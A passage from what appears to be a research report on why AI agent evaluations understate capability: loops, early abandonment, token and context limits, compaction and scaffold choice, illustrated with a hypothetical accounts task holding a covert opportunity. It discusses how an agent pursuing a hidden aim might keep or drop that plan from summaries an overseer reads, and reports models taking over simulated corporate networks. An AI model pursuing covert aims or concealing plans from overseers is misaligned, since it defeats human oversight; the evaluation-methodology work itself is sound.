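| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 (late 2023) | o1 |
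|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Premature abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repetition fell from more than a third of failures to one in sixteen, while abandonment rose from about a quarter to half. METR also counts handing in an unchecked answer as abandonment. Kwa and colleagues warn that o1 solved more tasks, so the tasks it still failed were harder.

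The two models also used different scaffolds. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time. For o1, the scaffold generated six possible commands at each step, had the model score them, and ran the one with the highest score. To add variety, it generated three of the six without regard to the current plan, which may have broken some loops. The counts are good evidence that these two agents failed differently, but they don't show how much of the difference came from the models.

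METR's examples also show how hard it can be to judge a run before it ends. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried several times to repair a Python file with a text-editing command but kept producing indentation errors and duplicated code. It then rewrote the whole file and succeeded. If a step limit had stopped the run before the rewrite, the transcript would have looked like a loop.

Later evidence suggests that repetition is now a less prominent failure in leading models, though it has not disappeared. *OSWorld 2.0* lists five recurring weaknesses of computer-using agents, and repetition is not among them. In the simulated business projects described earlier, agents that failed had usually submitted an answer rather than run out of tool calls.

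Chen and colleagues found loops in Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as in small models. It looped the least of the three Gemini models they compared when it had its full history, but it looped 2.9 times as often when the scaffold summarised that history. With summaries, it failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't. Loops can also occur inside a single message. Roig (2025) read 900 runs by three open-weight models for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, which lists such text loops among the signs of fragile execution.

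### Loops in the scaffold's code

Some loops would continue with any model because the software has no effective stopping rule. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for these loops in source code. It traces paths that lead back to another model call, tool call or agent, and checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole path. A limit on an inner loop, for example, doesn't stop an outer loop from restarting it.

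A scan of 6,549 agent projects found 340 candidate loops. A language model helped narrow these to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The largest group was 17 loops that retried after an error without a limit. Another 16 kept making tool calls, and 14 kept several agents talking to each other.

In one project, a planning component kept asking a model for a plan until it could interpret the reply. The code hid any errors, so a model that kept using the wrong format would receive the same request indefinitely. An assistant published by NVIDIA responded to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again. AISI's scaffold similarly sent "continue" prompts to agents that had given up, but a token limit guaranteed that the run would end.

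The scan shows that software can cause endless loops, but it does not measure how often they spoil evaluations. Hou and colleagues examined applications rather than test scaffolds, and they confirmed that the code could loop without limit, not that it had done so in use. They found such code in fewer than 1% of the projects. Their method may have missed other cases, and it excluded those in which a model makes no progress for reasons not visible in the code.

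In a test with a token budget, an endless software loop continues until the run exhausts its budget. The transcript may show hundreds of similar model replies, so a reader could easily blame the model. Evaluators have to check whether the model repeated the action on its own or the scaffold sent it back to the same point.

### A loop before the covert opportunity

The accounts test shows how a loop in routine work can decide the result. Suppose each step uses 10,000 tokens, including the history that the model rereads, so the budget of 5 million tokens allows 500 steps. Each month of accounts takes 40 steps, so all twelve take 480. The agent closes January and is halfway through February when it finds the bank statement unreadable. It could rebuild the payments from the invoices, but first it keeps reopening the file.

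| Steps lost to the loop | Steps left for useful work | How far the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 480 | It closes all twelve months |
| 60 | 440 | It closes November, having met the October opportunity |
| 140 | 360 | It closes September and runs out of tokens |
| 440 | 60 | It never gets past February |

Only an agent that loses 20 steps or fewer to looping can earn the point. One that loses 60 may carry out the covert aim perfectly in October, but it scores zero because the December books are unfinished. One that loses 140 never reaches the opportunity to pursue that aim. Doubling the step budget would let both agents finish, but it wouldn't help an agent that never leaves the loop.

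A loop in routine work gives weak evidence about an agent's ability to scheme. A covert plan will also meet obstacles, and an agent that can't change its approach may not get past them. Repeated requests might also attract the overseer's attention.

It is harder to say how many looping runs would have succeeded without the loops. Hard problems cause both failure and looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of its attempts at hard mathematics problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's higher failure rate in looping runs therefore doesn't prove that the loops caused the failures.

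Chen and colleagues came closer to a direct test by training models to avoid loops. They took each looping action from a model's own runs, paired it with the first later action that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the later one. The training used no information about which runs had succeeded. With summarised history, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that looped fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, looping fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

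For Qwen3-32B, that is roughly one extra success for every three or four looping runs removed. The ratio is a rough guide, because training may have changed the models in other ways and the tasks involved no scheming. But it suggests that looping hid some of the larger model's ability, and that the small model would have failed most of its looping runs anyway.

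## How context, token and time limits change the result

The agent in Run 3 of the accounts test, which works steadily but runs out of tokens in August, might have passed with a larger budget. How often this happens depends on limits that the evaluators choose. Several studies from 2026 measured how scores change with those limits, using tasks such as hacking, programming, mathematics and medical questions. None of them tested scheming, so they show that limits can hide ability, but not how much they hide an agent's ability to act covertly.

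### How a run fills the context window

Because the scaffold resends the whole history at every step, the model has more to reread each time. If the instructions take up *c* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens, the total that the model has processed after *n* steps is roughly

*cn* + *an*(*n* + 1)/2

The second part grows with the square of the number of steps, so later steps use many more tokens than early ones. The earlier loop example simplified this by assuming that the accounts agent used a flat 10,000 tokens per step. If the instructions instead take up 5,000 tokens and each step adds 500, a budget of 5 million tokens runs out after 131 steps, in April, when the history is only about 70,000 tokens long. Doubling the budget allows 58 more steps.

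If the budget is large enough, the context window fills before the budget runs out. A 200,000-token window is full after 390 steps, which falls in October (steps 361 to 400), the month that contains the covert opportunity.

When the context window is full, a scaffold can end the run, as AISI's did in the study of 6,390 transcripts. It can also delete the oldest messages, which may include the instructions or the record of finished work, or use compaction to summarise them.

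### What compaction adds and loses

The largest of these studies, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), used compaction. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models tested, the model summarized the earlier turns and continued from the summary.

The table applies the same threshold to the accounts agent and assumes that each summary takes up 10,000 tokens.

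| Token budget | Steps without compaction | Steps with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 131 (April) | 131 (April) |
| 10 million | 189 (May) | 189 (May) |
| 50 million | 390 (October, window full) | About 700 |
| 100 million | 390 (October, window full) | About 1,400 |

Closing all twelve months takes 480 steps. The agent needs about 34 million tokens to finish with compaction and can't finish on any budget without it. An evaluator who raised the budget without adding compaction would see the score stop improving at about 40 million tokens and might conclude that the model had reached its limit.

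A summary keeps what seemed important when the model wrote it. It may leave out an exact amount, a file name or the fact that an approach has already failed. This is one reason agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments looped more when the scaffold summarised their history.

Losing details in a summary could be more serious in a scheming test. If the agent learned of the second aim from a document it read in January, a summary written in June may not mention it. An agent with a covert plan may forget the plan if it leaves it out of the summary, but if it includes the plan, an overseer who reads the transcript can find it. Agents in long deployments would often face this problem, but a test without compaction leaves it out.

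### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What it restricts | What tends to use it up |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Text the model can read at one time | Long tool results that stay in the history |
| Token budget | Total text processed in the run | Rereading a long history |
| Turn limit | Number of replies from the model | Many small steps |
| Time limit | Hours on the clock | Slow programs or a slow model provider |
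| Cost cap | Money spent | An expensive model |

Evaluators state their limits in different units, which makes tests hard to compare. To put the limits on one scale, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens their own agents had used by the time they reached each published limit. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, usually has a limit of up to 250 turns, which was equivalent to about 16 million tokens. A limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, was equivalent to about 7.3 million tokens.

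Studies can count tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues counted all input, output and reasoning tokens equally. *Agent in a Bottle* counted output tokens twice and cached input at one tenth. Cached input is text that the provider has stored from an earlier call and can process with less computation. Most of what an agent reads in a long run is old history, so a 5-million-token cap under *Agent in a Bottle*'s rules could allow up to 50 million tokens if all tokens were counted equally.

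Runs with the same token limit can also differ widely in cost. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A $50 cap would stop the Claude agents a little over halfway through the run and leave the other two unaffected.

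Time limits can make a run fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a slow server. McFadyen and colleagues allowed models 90 minutes for each reply and repeated every run in which a reply took longer, so none of their recorded failures came from that timeout.

### A score as a curve over budget

Because the result depends on the budget, a single score describes only one point on a curve. Let *κᵢ* be the number of tokens that run *i* had used when it first succeeded. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, McFadyen and colleagues define the score at budget *t* as

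*S*(*t*) = (number of runs that succeed with *κᵢ* ≤ *t*) / (number of runs)

Evaluators can plot success rate against budget from one set of long runs, because they can work out which runs would already have succeeded at any smaller budget. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

AISI's hacking suite has six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours. AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. Any failure on that task under the cap was a false negative if the evaluators took it to mean that the model lacked the skill.

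Using long runs to estimate performance at small budgets assumes that the agent would have acted the same way with a smaller one. An agent that knows its budget is small might take shortcuts and succeed sooner, so the curve may understate performance at the low end. At the high end, the curve is based on fewer runs because long runs are expensive. In AISI's curves for its simulated corporate network, the averages for three of the models cover 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

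### Evidence that larger budgets reveal more ability

In March 2026 AISI and the AI security company Irregular published results from each running part of its own private hacking tests with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older models gained less.

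AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A test that stopped at 4 million tokens, after one doubling, would show a gain of only about five points. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. But older models gained less with the same type of scaffold, so the difference is probably mostly due to the models.

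The pattern was stronger on AISI's simulated networks, where an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance did not plateau. The corporate network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no full takeovers, even by models that could complete one with a larger budget.

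AISI's explanation for why token limits affect long tasks most is that these tasks need more tokens. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it found the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. This number rose with the time a skilled human would need, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The relationship varies a good deal between tasks, but a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. If covert tasks follow the same rule, placing the opportunity for a covert act later in a job raises the budget needed to observe it, even if the act is simple.

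Token limits can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, AISI estimated a horizon of about 2 hours for the best models with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it probably extends beyond the tasks AISI could observe. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite earlier in the year.

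The apparent speed of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on the same tasks. Newer models solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, but their token savings were less consistent. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore hide more of what this year's model can do. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

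### Where more tokens barely help

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks that don't involve hacking, and compared the score on each at the largest budget in common use with the score at a much higher cap. The last column below shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, because some budgets rose much more than others.

| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
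|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | About 12 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

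More tokens don't always raise scores. The clearest evidence is HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens and a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro were also nearly flat at the largest budgets.

The TerminalBench result is harder to judge. The gain was only 1.3 points, but the budget rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The figures are also rough, since FrontierMath had only 12 tasks and its gains varied across models by about 11 points either side of the average.

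The hacking results may not extend to all software tasks. AISI notes that METR's results suggest scores on some software tasks may stop rising at high token budgets. Yet in its later post, AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both findings can hold if most of the gain comes before the largest budgets already in use. Evaluators would then need to know whether their own budget is below or above the point where most of the gain has been made. Published budgets for SWE-Bench Pro ranged from 473,000 to 16 million tokens.

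A curve can also level off for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues saw this with the oldest model they compared, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and with the newest, Mythos Preview, which had completed most of the steps. They also warn that an apparent plateau may come from a turn cap or a timeout that stops agents from using the extra tokens.

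A model can hit its token limit without being held back by it. The strongest case comes from *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which government institutes from several countries had two open models, E and F, attempt each of the 40 hacking tasks in the benchmark Cybench ten times. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly changed model E's success rate, even though E had used all 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs.

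The transcripts suggest that more tokens gave Model E more time to repeat itself. The evaluators' software found consecutive reasoning steps that were nearly the same in 55.3% of Model E's runs, compared with 3.6% of Model F's. Model F tended to give up instead, and reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs.

Doubling the token budget once is a modest test, since even AISI's example of a rapidly improving model would gain only about five points from it. But Seah and colleagues also found that returns had diminished before 1 million tokens, so the curve was nearly flat over a fivefold range. The result is convincing for these two models on these tasks. It doesn't contradict the findings for newer models, which AISI found could use large budgets.

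AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack, and help little when feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues found partial support for this when they let agents submit many answers in one run and, in half the runs, told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. But on three of the other four benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on eventual success.

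If the explanation is right, a larger budget may help with only part of a scheming test. The accounts agent can check whether the books balance, but it usually can't check whether the reviewer has noticed anything. More tokens would help it reach October, but might not make it better at acting covertly once there.

### Lifting a cap that had stopped runs

*Agent in a Bottle*, from October 2026, shows more directly what a cap can hide, because its researchers repeated the runs that had hit one. They asked agents to build a cheap program or a small model to process millions of items, such as product listings. Each run was limited to ten hours and 5 million tokens, using the weighted count described above.

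The cap stopped 21 of the 60 runs, and in eight of those the agent had not yet delivered the file the grader needed. The agents had tools for checking the remaining budget and were told that the run would end when the budget ran out. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of items through paid calls and soon used up what was left.

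The researchers reran all 21 with the cap stated but not enforced. On a task of detecting AI-written text, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, Claude Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.500 to 0.800, so under the cap, a fairly capable agent had looked no better than chance. On a shopping-search task, GPT-5.6 Sol gained little and still reached only about half the score it got by answering items one at a time. With the new runs included, 47 of 60 still fell short of the same models' item-by-item scores, compared with 48 before.

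The cap therefore explained a few large failures but not most of the shortfall. Even the large gains may be partly luck. Each agent got only one new attempt, which started from the beginning rather than from where it had stopped. The researchers repeated only runs that had hit the cap, and runs chosen because something went wrong will often go better the second time.

Some of the worst results came from agents that never came close to the token limit. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used a tool to open a file with millions of items, but the tool displayed only 49 lines and a notice that there were more. The agent concluded that the file had 49 items, answered those, and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would not have changed the result.

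### Stopping runs early to save money

Single runs with large budgets cost less than one might expect. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged under $1 on easy problems and approached $100 on a few hard ones. The expense comes from repeating runs, since ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100 for one model at $10 a run. Evaluators therefore have a reason to stop runs that look hopeless.

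Irregular proposed choosing a stopping point by measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is so small that few attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that will never succeed. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget at which it is lowest.

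Suppose evaluators run 100 attempts, and tokens cost $0.20 per million. Ten attempts succeed after 4 million tokens each, 20 after 8 million and eight after 40 million. The other 62 never succeed. Each attempt ends when the agent succeeds or reaches the token limit.

| Limit per run (tokens) | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $98 | 10 | $9.80 |
| 10 million | $180 | 30 | $6.00 |
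| 50 million | $724 | 38 | $19.05 |

Cost per success is lowest with a limit of 10 million tokens, but that limit misses eight of the 38 successes. Someone who wants to know whether an attack is affordable might reasonably accept this. It is the wrong limit for an inability argument, which depends on whether the model can succeed at all. If those eight later successes were the only ones on the hardest task, the model would score zero on that task at this limit.

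Evaluators can also stop individual runs that appear stuck. McFadyen and colleagues had a second language model compare each agent's submissions and ended a run if three in a row were equivalent. This saves money on agents like Model E, but a strict rule could have ended the METR run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired its file after several failed edits.

A stopping rule that works for one model may also fail for the next. Stopping at 1 million tokens would have lost Seah and colleagues few successes, but it would have hidden most of what AISI observed on long tasks. Evaluators can test a rule by letting a random sample of the runs it would stop continue. If some of them succeed, the rule is too strict. Evaluators should also record stopped runs as cut off, not as failed, since nobody knows how they would have ended. AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test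 by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

### Budgets in AISI's hardest test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The network has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

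According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. AISI left the interrupted run out of the success rate. If it had counted the run as a failure, GPT-6 Astra would have appeared slightly less reliable for a reason that had nothing to do with the model.

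In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that these runs took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. A limit of 50 million tokens, which was unusually generous in March, would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they succeeded. A 24-hour limit would have let at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs finish but stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's, so a difference in speed would have looked like a difference in ability.

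A misconfigured router also made the test easier than AISI intended, because an agent could disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. It could then reach protected services and the servers that control user accounts without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. The error removed an early obstacle, unlike in Cooling Tower, where an early obstacle hid later skills. The successful runs therefore show that the models could defeat the inner defences, but not that they could have reached them by the intended route.

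## How the scaffold changes the result

A model with a generous budget can still fail a task because of the software around it. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in four scaffolds. One model, Kimi K2.7, averaged 70 points out of 100 on a set of multi-day workplace tasks in the OpenCode scaffold, but 12 in Codex CLI. All the low-scoring runs ended normally, so an evaluator who had tried only Codex CLI would have had little reason to suspect the scaffold. Other comparisons have found almost no difference between scaffolds.

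### What each part can cause or cure

Evaluators can examine how each part of a scaffold contributes to early stopping, looping or running out of budget. The table shows this for the accounts test. The system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives before the task.

| Part | How it can lose a run | How it can save one |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to ask when unsure makes the agent stop early | A warning that nobody will answer keeps the agent working |
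| Tool format | The agent keeps sending calls that the software rejects, so it loops and wastes its budget | The software corrects small formatting errors |
| Error messages | A bare "failed" leads the agent to reopen the unreadable statement again and again | A message that the file is damaged gives the agent a reason to end the loop |
| Memory | Old results use up the budget, or a summary omits a failed attempt and the agent repeats it | A list of closed months and failed attempts prevents repeated work |
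| Stopping and submission rules | The scaffold treats a progress report as the final answer and ends the run early | The scaffold checks for unfinished months before it accepts an answer |

Faults of this kind are common. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used a language model to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. On the two that involve scientific computing, almost every run contained at least one failed tool call, even when the agent completed the task. Agents that corrected a failed call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Stronger agents probably correct more of their errors, so this ratio doesn't show how much a better tool format would help. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent also met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing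 browser or a missing file.

A scaffold's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. AssistantBench, one of the three benchmarks, instructed agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold instructed them to return an answer anyway and mark a separate field "false". Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer. AssistantBench also instructed agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the information it needed.

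A submission rule can hide ability even when the agent has done the work. On a benchmark that required agents to produce documents and other files, Zhang and colleagues found that MiniMax M3 averaged only 36 points in the Codex CLI scaffold. Just over a third of its runs there ended normally and left something the grader could score. Those runs averaged about 95, though they may have been the easier ones. But the same model averaged 80 to 93 across all its runs in the other three scaffolds, so most of the shortfall probably came from the combination of this model and Codex CLI.

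### Curing one failure can expose another

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the stopping rule and the memory separately. Agents had to find 10 to 100 matching items in software projects and submit them. An ordinary scaffold let the agent stop whenever it chose. A second scaffold did not let the agent end the run until it had submitted enough correct items. A third also kept a record of the agent's searches and submissions, removed duplicates and moved the agent on to results it had not yet seen.

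GPT-4.1 succeeded on 31% of tasks with one version of the ordinary scaffold, 39% with the scaffold that blocked early stops, and 72% with the scaffold that also tracked progress. The uncertainty range for the increase from 31% to 39% included zero, so blocking early stops may have had no effect.

In a second set of tasks, which involved small data checks and repairs, GPT-5.4 finished none in the ordinary scaffold. It stopped early in 46% of runs and exhausted its budget in the rest. When the scaffold blocked early stops, the agent exhausted its budget in every run and still finished no tasks. Tracking the unfinished items raised its success rate to 25%. An evaluator who counted only early stops would have concluded that blocking them had solved the problem.

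### Small and large models in four scaffolds

A scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested two small models and one frontier model on 100 command-line tasks in four scaffolds. The small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, have 9 billion parameters each, and the frontier model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion. The table gives average success over three trials.

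| Scaffold | Main features | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | Minimal, without compaction | 43.0% | 57.7% | 75.8% |
| vanillux2agent | Made for small models, tolerates formatting errors, without compaction | 43.1% | 55.1% | 79.7% |
| terminus-2 | Requires structured text and keystrokes to a live terminal, with compaction | 40.1% | 47.1% | 84.2% |
| OpenHands | Separate tools for commands, files and task lists, with compaction | 25.0% | 49.5% | 72.8% |

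Terminus-2 was the best scaffold for GLM-5.2 and the worst for Tmax-9B. The gap between the two models was 18 points in mini-swe-agent and 37 in terminus-2, so the choice of scaffold could double the apparent difference in ability. Suvarna and colleagues think that small models have trouble with the complicated format that terminus-2 requires. Differences of a few points mean little, since GLM-5.2 averaged 72.8% in vanillux2agent in a separate experiment with 32 attempts per task, seven points below its result in the table.

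The researchers also had GPT-5 look for nine kinds of fault in failed runs. In vanillux2agent, repeated steps, disobeyed instructions and inadequate checks were among the most frequent faults for all three models. The small models had each of these faults more often than GLM-5.2 did. Small and large models carried on past a sensible stopping point at similar rates.

Looping after context overflow was rare in this scaffold, occurring in at most 2.8% of failed runs. An agent with this fault reaches its context limit and then proposes a "new" approach that is logically the same as one that already failed. The rate may be low partly because the scaffold doesn't use compaction, so an agent that fills its context window has little opportunity to continue and loop. The figure is therefore weak evidence that looping is rare in scaffolds that do use compaction, especially since Chen and colleagues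 found that summaries made looping more common.

### Large effects and null results

Some comparisons show large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) uses the leaderboard's data to compare a specialised programming scaffold with a general-purpose one on the same software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the general one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. Different teams with different resources built the two scaffolds, so the data don't show which part of the scaffolds caused the gap. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a preregistered comparison in which the same model's results differed by up to 28 points across three scaffolds.

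Several studies of programming tasks found little or no benefit from changing the scaffold. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared the mini-swe-agent scaffold with three more elaborate ones, running four models on 58 sequences of coding requests. The more elaborate scaffold gave no clear gain in any of the twelve comparisons and a clear loss in five. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the choice among three scaffolds explained 0.3% of the variation in whether runs succeeded, and the choice among three models explained only 2.7%.

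These results are compatible with the large effects, because the scaffolds in the null results were mature, general-purpose programming tools and the models had probably been trained with similar ones. Scaffolds tend to make a larger difference when they suit the model or the task poorly. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that earlier work also found weaker models more sensitive to their scaffold. But even a good programming scaffold can do well on one task and badly on another. In Codex CLI, MiniMax M3 averaged 87 points on a test of long plans, its highest score across four scaffolds, but only 31 on difficult software repairs, its lowest. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a null result from programming will hold for a scheming test in an office setting.

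Scaffolds with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *Finding the Right Fit* cites differences of up to 40-fold elsewhere. A token budget that is large enough in one scaffold can therefore cut off runs that would have succeeded in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on investment-banking tasks, found that the scaffold affected scores modestly but running time substantially.

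Increasing a model's reasoning effort does not reliably raise its score either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort for four models across different scaffolds and benchmarks. With higher effort, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. But for the three Claude models, the higher setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the finding may not apply to later models that reason at much greater length.

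METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether METR's simple scaffolds understate what models can do by comparing them with the coding products of two leading developers. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a simple loop. The other, Triframe, picks among several possible actions at each step, much like the scaffold METR used for o1.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly improved time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is no better than chance. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. When METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, the preliminary result barely changed.

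METR's test of Claude Code and Codex has limits. METR adapted the products to run without a person, and thinks prompts against giving up early might have moderately improved their results. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was there. People who use these products mostly check in on the work, so a product can be excellent in daily use but no better than a simple loop when run unattended. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test models in these products, but a reply in the essay's comments says it has.

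### Instructions to persist

The simplest change to a scaffold is to add a sentence telling the agent not to stop. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to its 2025 model, recommends telling the agent to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". It also recommends reminders to use tools instead of guessing and to plan before each tool call. OpenAI reported that the three instructions together raised the model's score on an internal version of a programming benchmark by close to 20%. The guide doesn't give a separate figure for the instruction to persist. In another comparison, explicit planning added 4%.

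A firmer prompt isn't always enough. AISI's opening instructions told agents to be tenacious, and several models still gave up. Cai and colleagues tried a more detailed instruction in Claude Code and Codex, asking agents to keep a checklist of accepted items, past searches and the number still to find. Both products completed seven of nine tasks with 50 items and three of nine with 100, with or without the checklist. The sample was small, but the extra instruction had little to add because the prompt already told agents to continue until they reached the target.

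Making an agent more persistent can also hurt its performance. When Dang and colleagues trained their small model on longer examples, its successes on one text-editing task fell from five of eight attempts to three, and its runs became almost twice as long. In its later guidance for GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to state when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

Telling an agent to persist can change what a scheming test measures. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) studies whether persistent agents break rules, using a scaffold that sends up to six automatic messages when an agent stops early. Each message begins with a notice that it doesn't come from the user. Without the notice, the agent might think the user was insisting on the task or giving permission. The accounts agent could make the same mistake if it hesitated over the October opportunity and then received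 a message to continue. Such a message might be acceptable in a capability test, but in a propensity test it could make the agent seem more willing to scheme than it would be unprompted.

### What a rescue during a run shows

Evaluators can learn more about a failure by intervening during the run. Suppose the accounts agent has reopened the February statement ten times. The evaluators make two copies of the run at that point, leave one alone, and tell the agent in the other that it has repeated an action without progress and should try something different. If that agent then rebuilds the payments from the invoices, the failure was probably not a limit of the model, because the message didn't mention invoices or accounting.

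*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of experiment at 200 points where software had detected a loop, a stall or faulty reasoning. The tasks included online shopping, software repair and using everyday apps. At each point, one copy of the agent continued unaided while another received a diagnosis and general advice, sometimes with lessons from earlier recoveries. By default, the small model Qwen3.5-9B served as both agent and adviser, so the help didn't depend on a more capable model.

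The agent overcame the immediate problem in 60.5% of the assisted copies and 33.5% of the unaided ones. Without the unaided copies, the researchers would have credited the advice with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The assisted copy's final score was higher in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and lower in 25.

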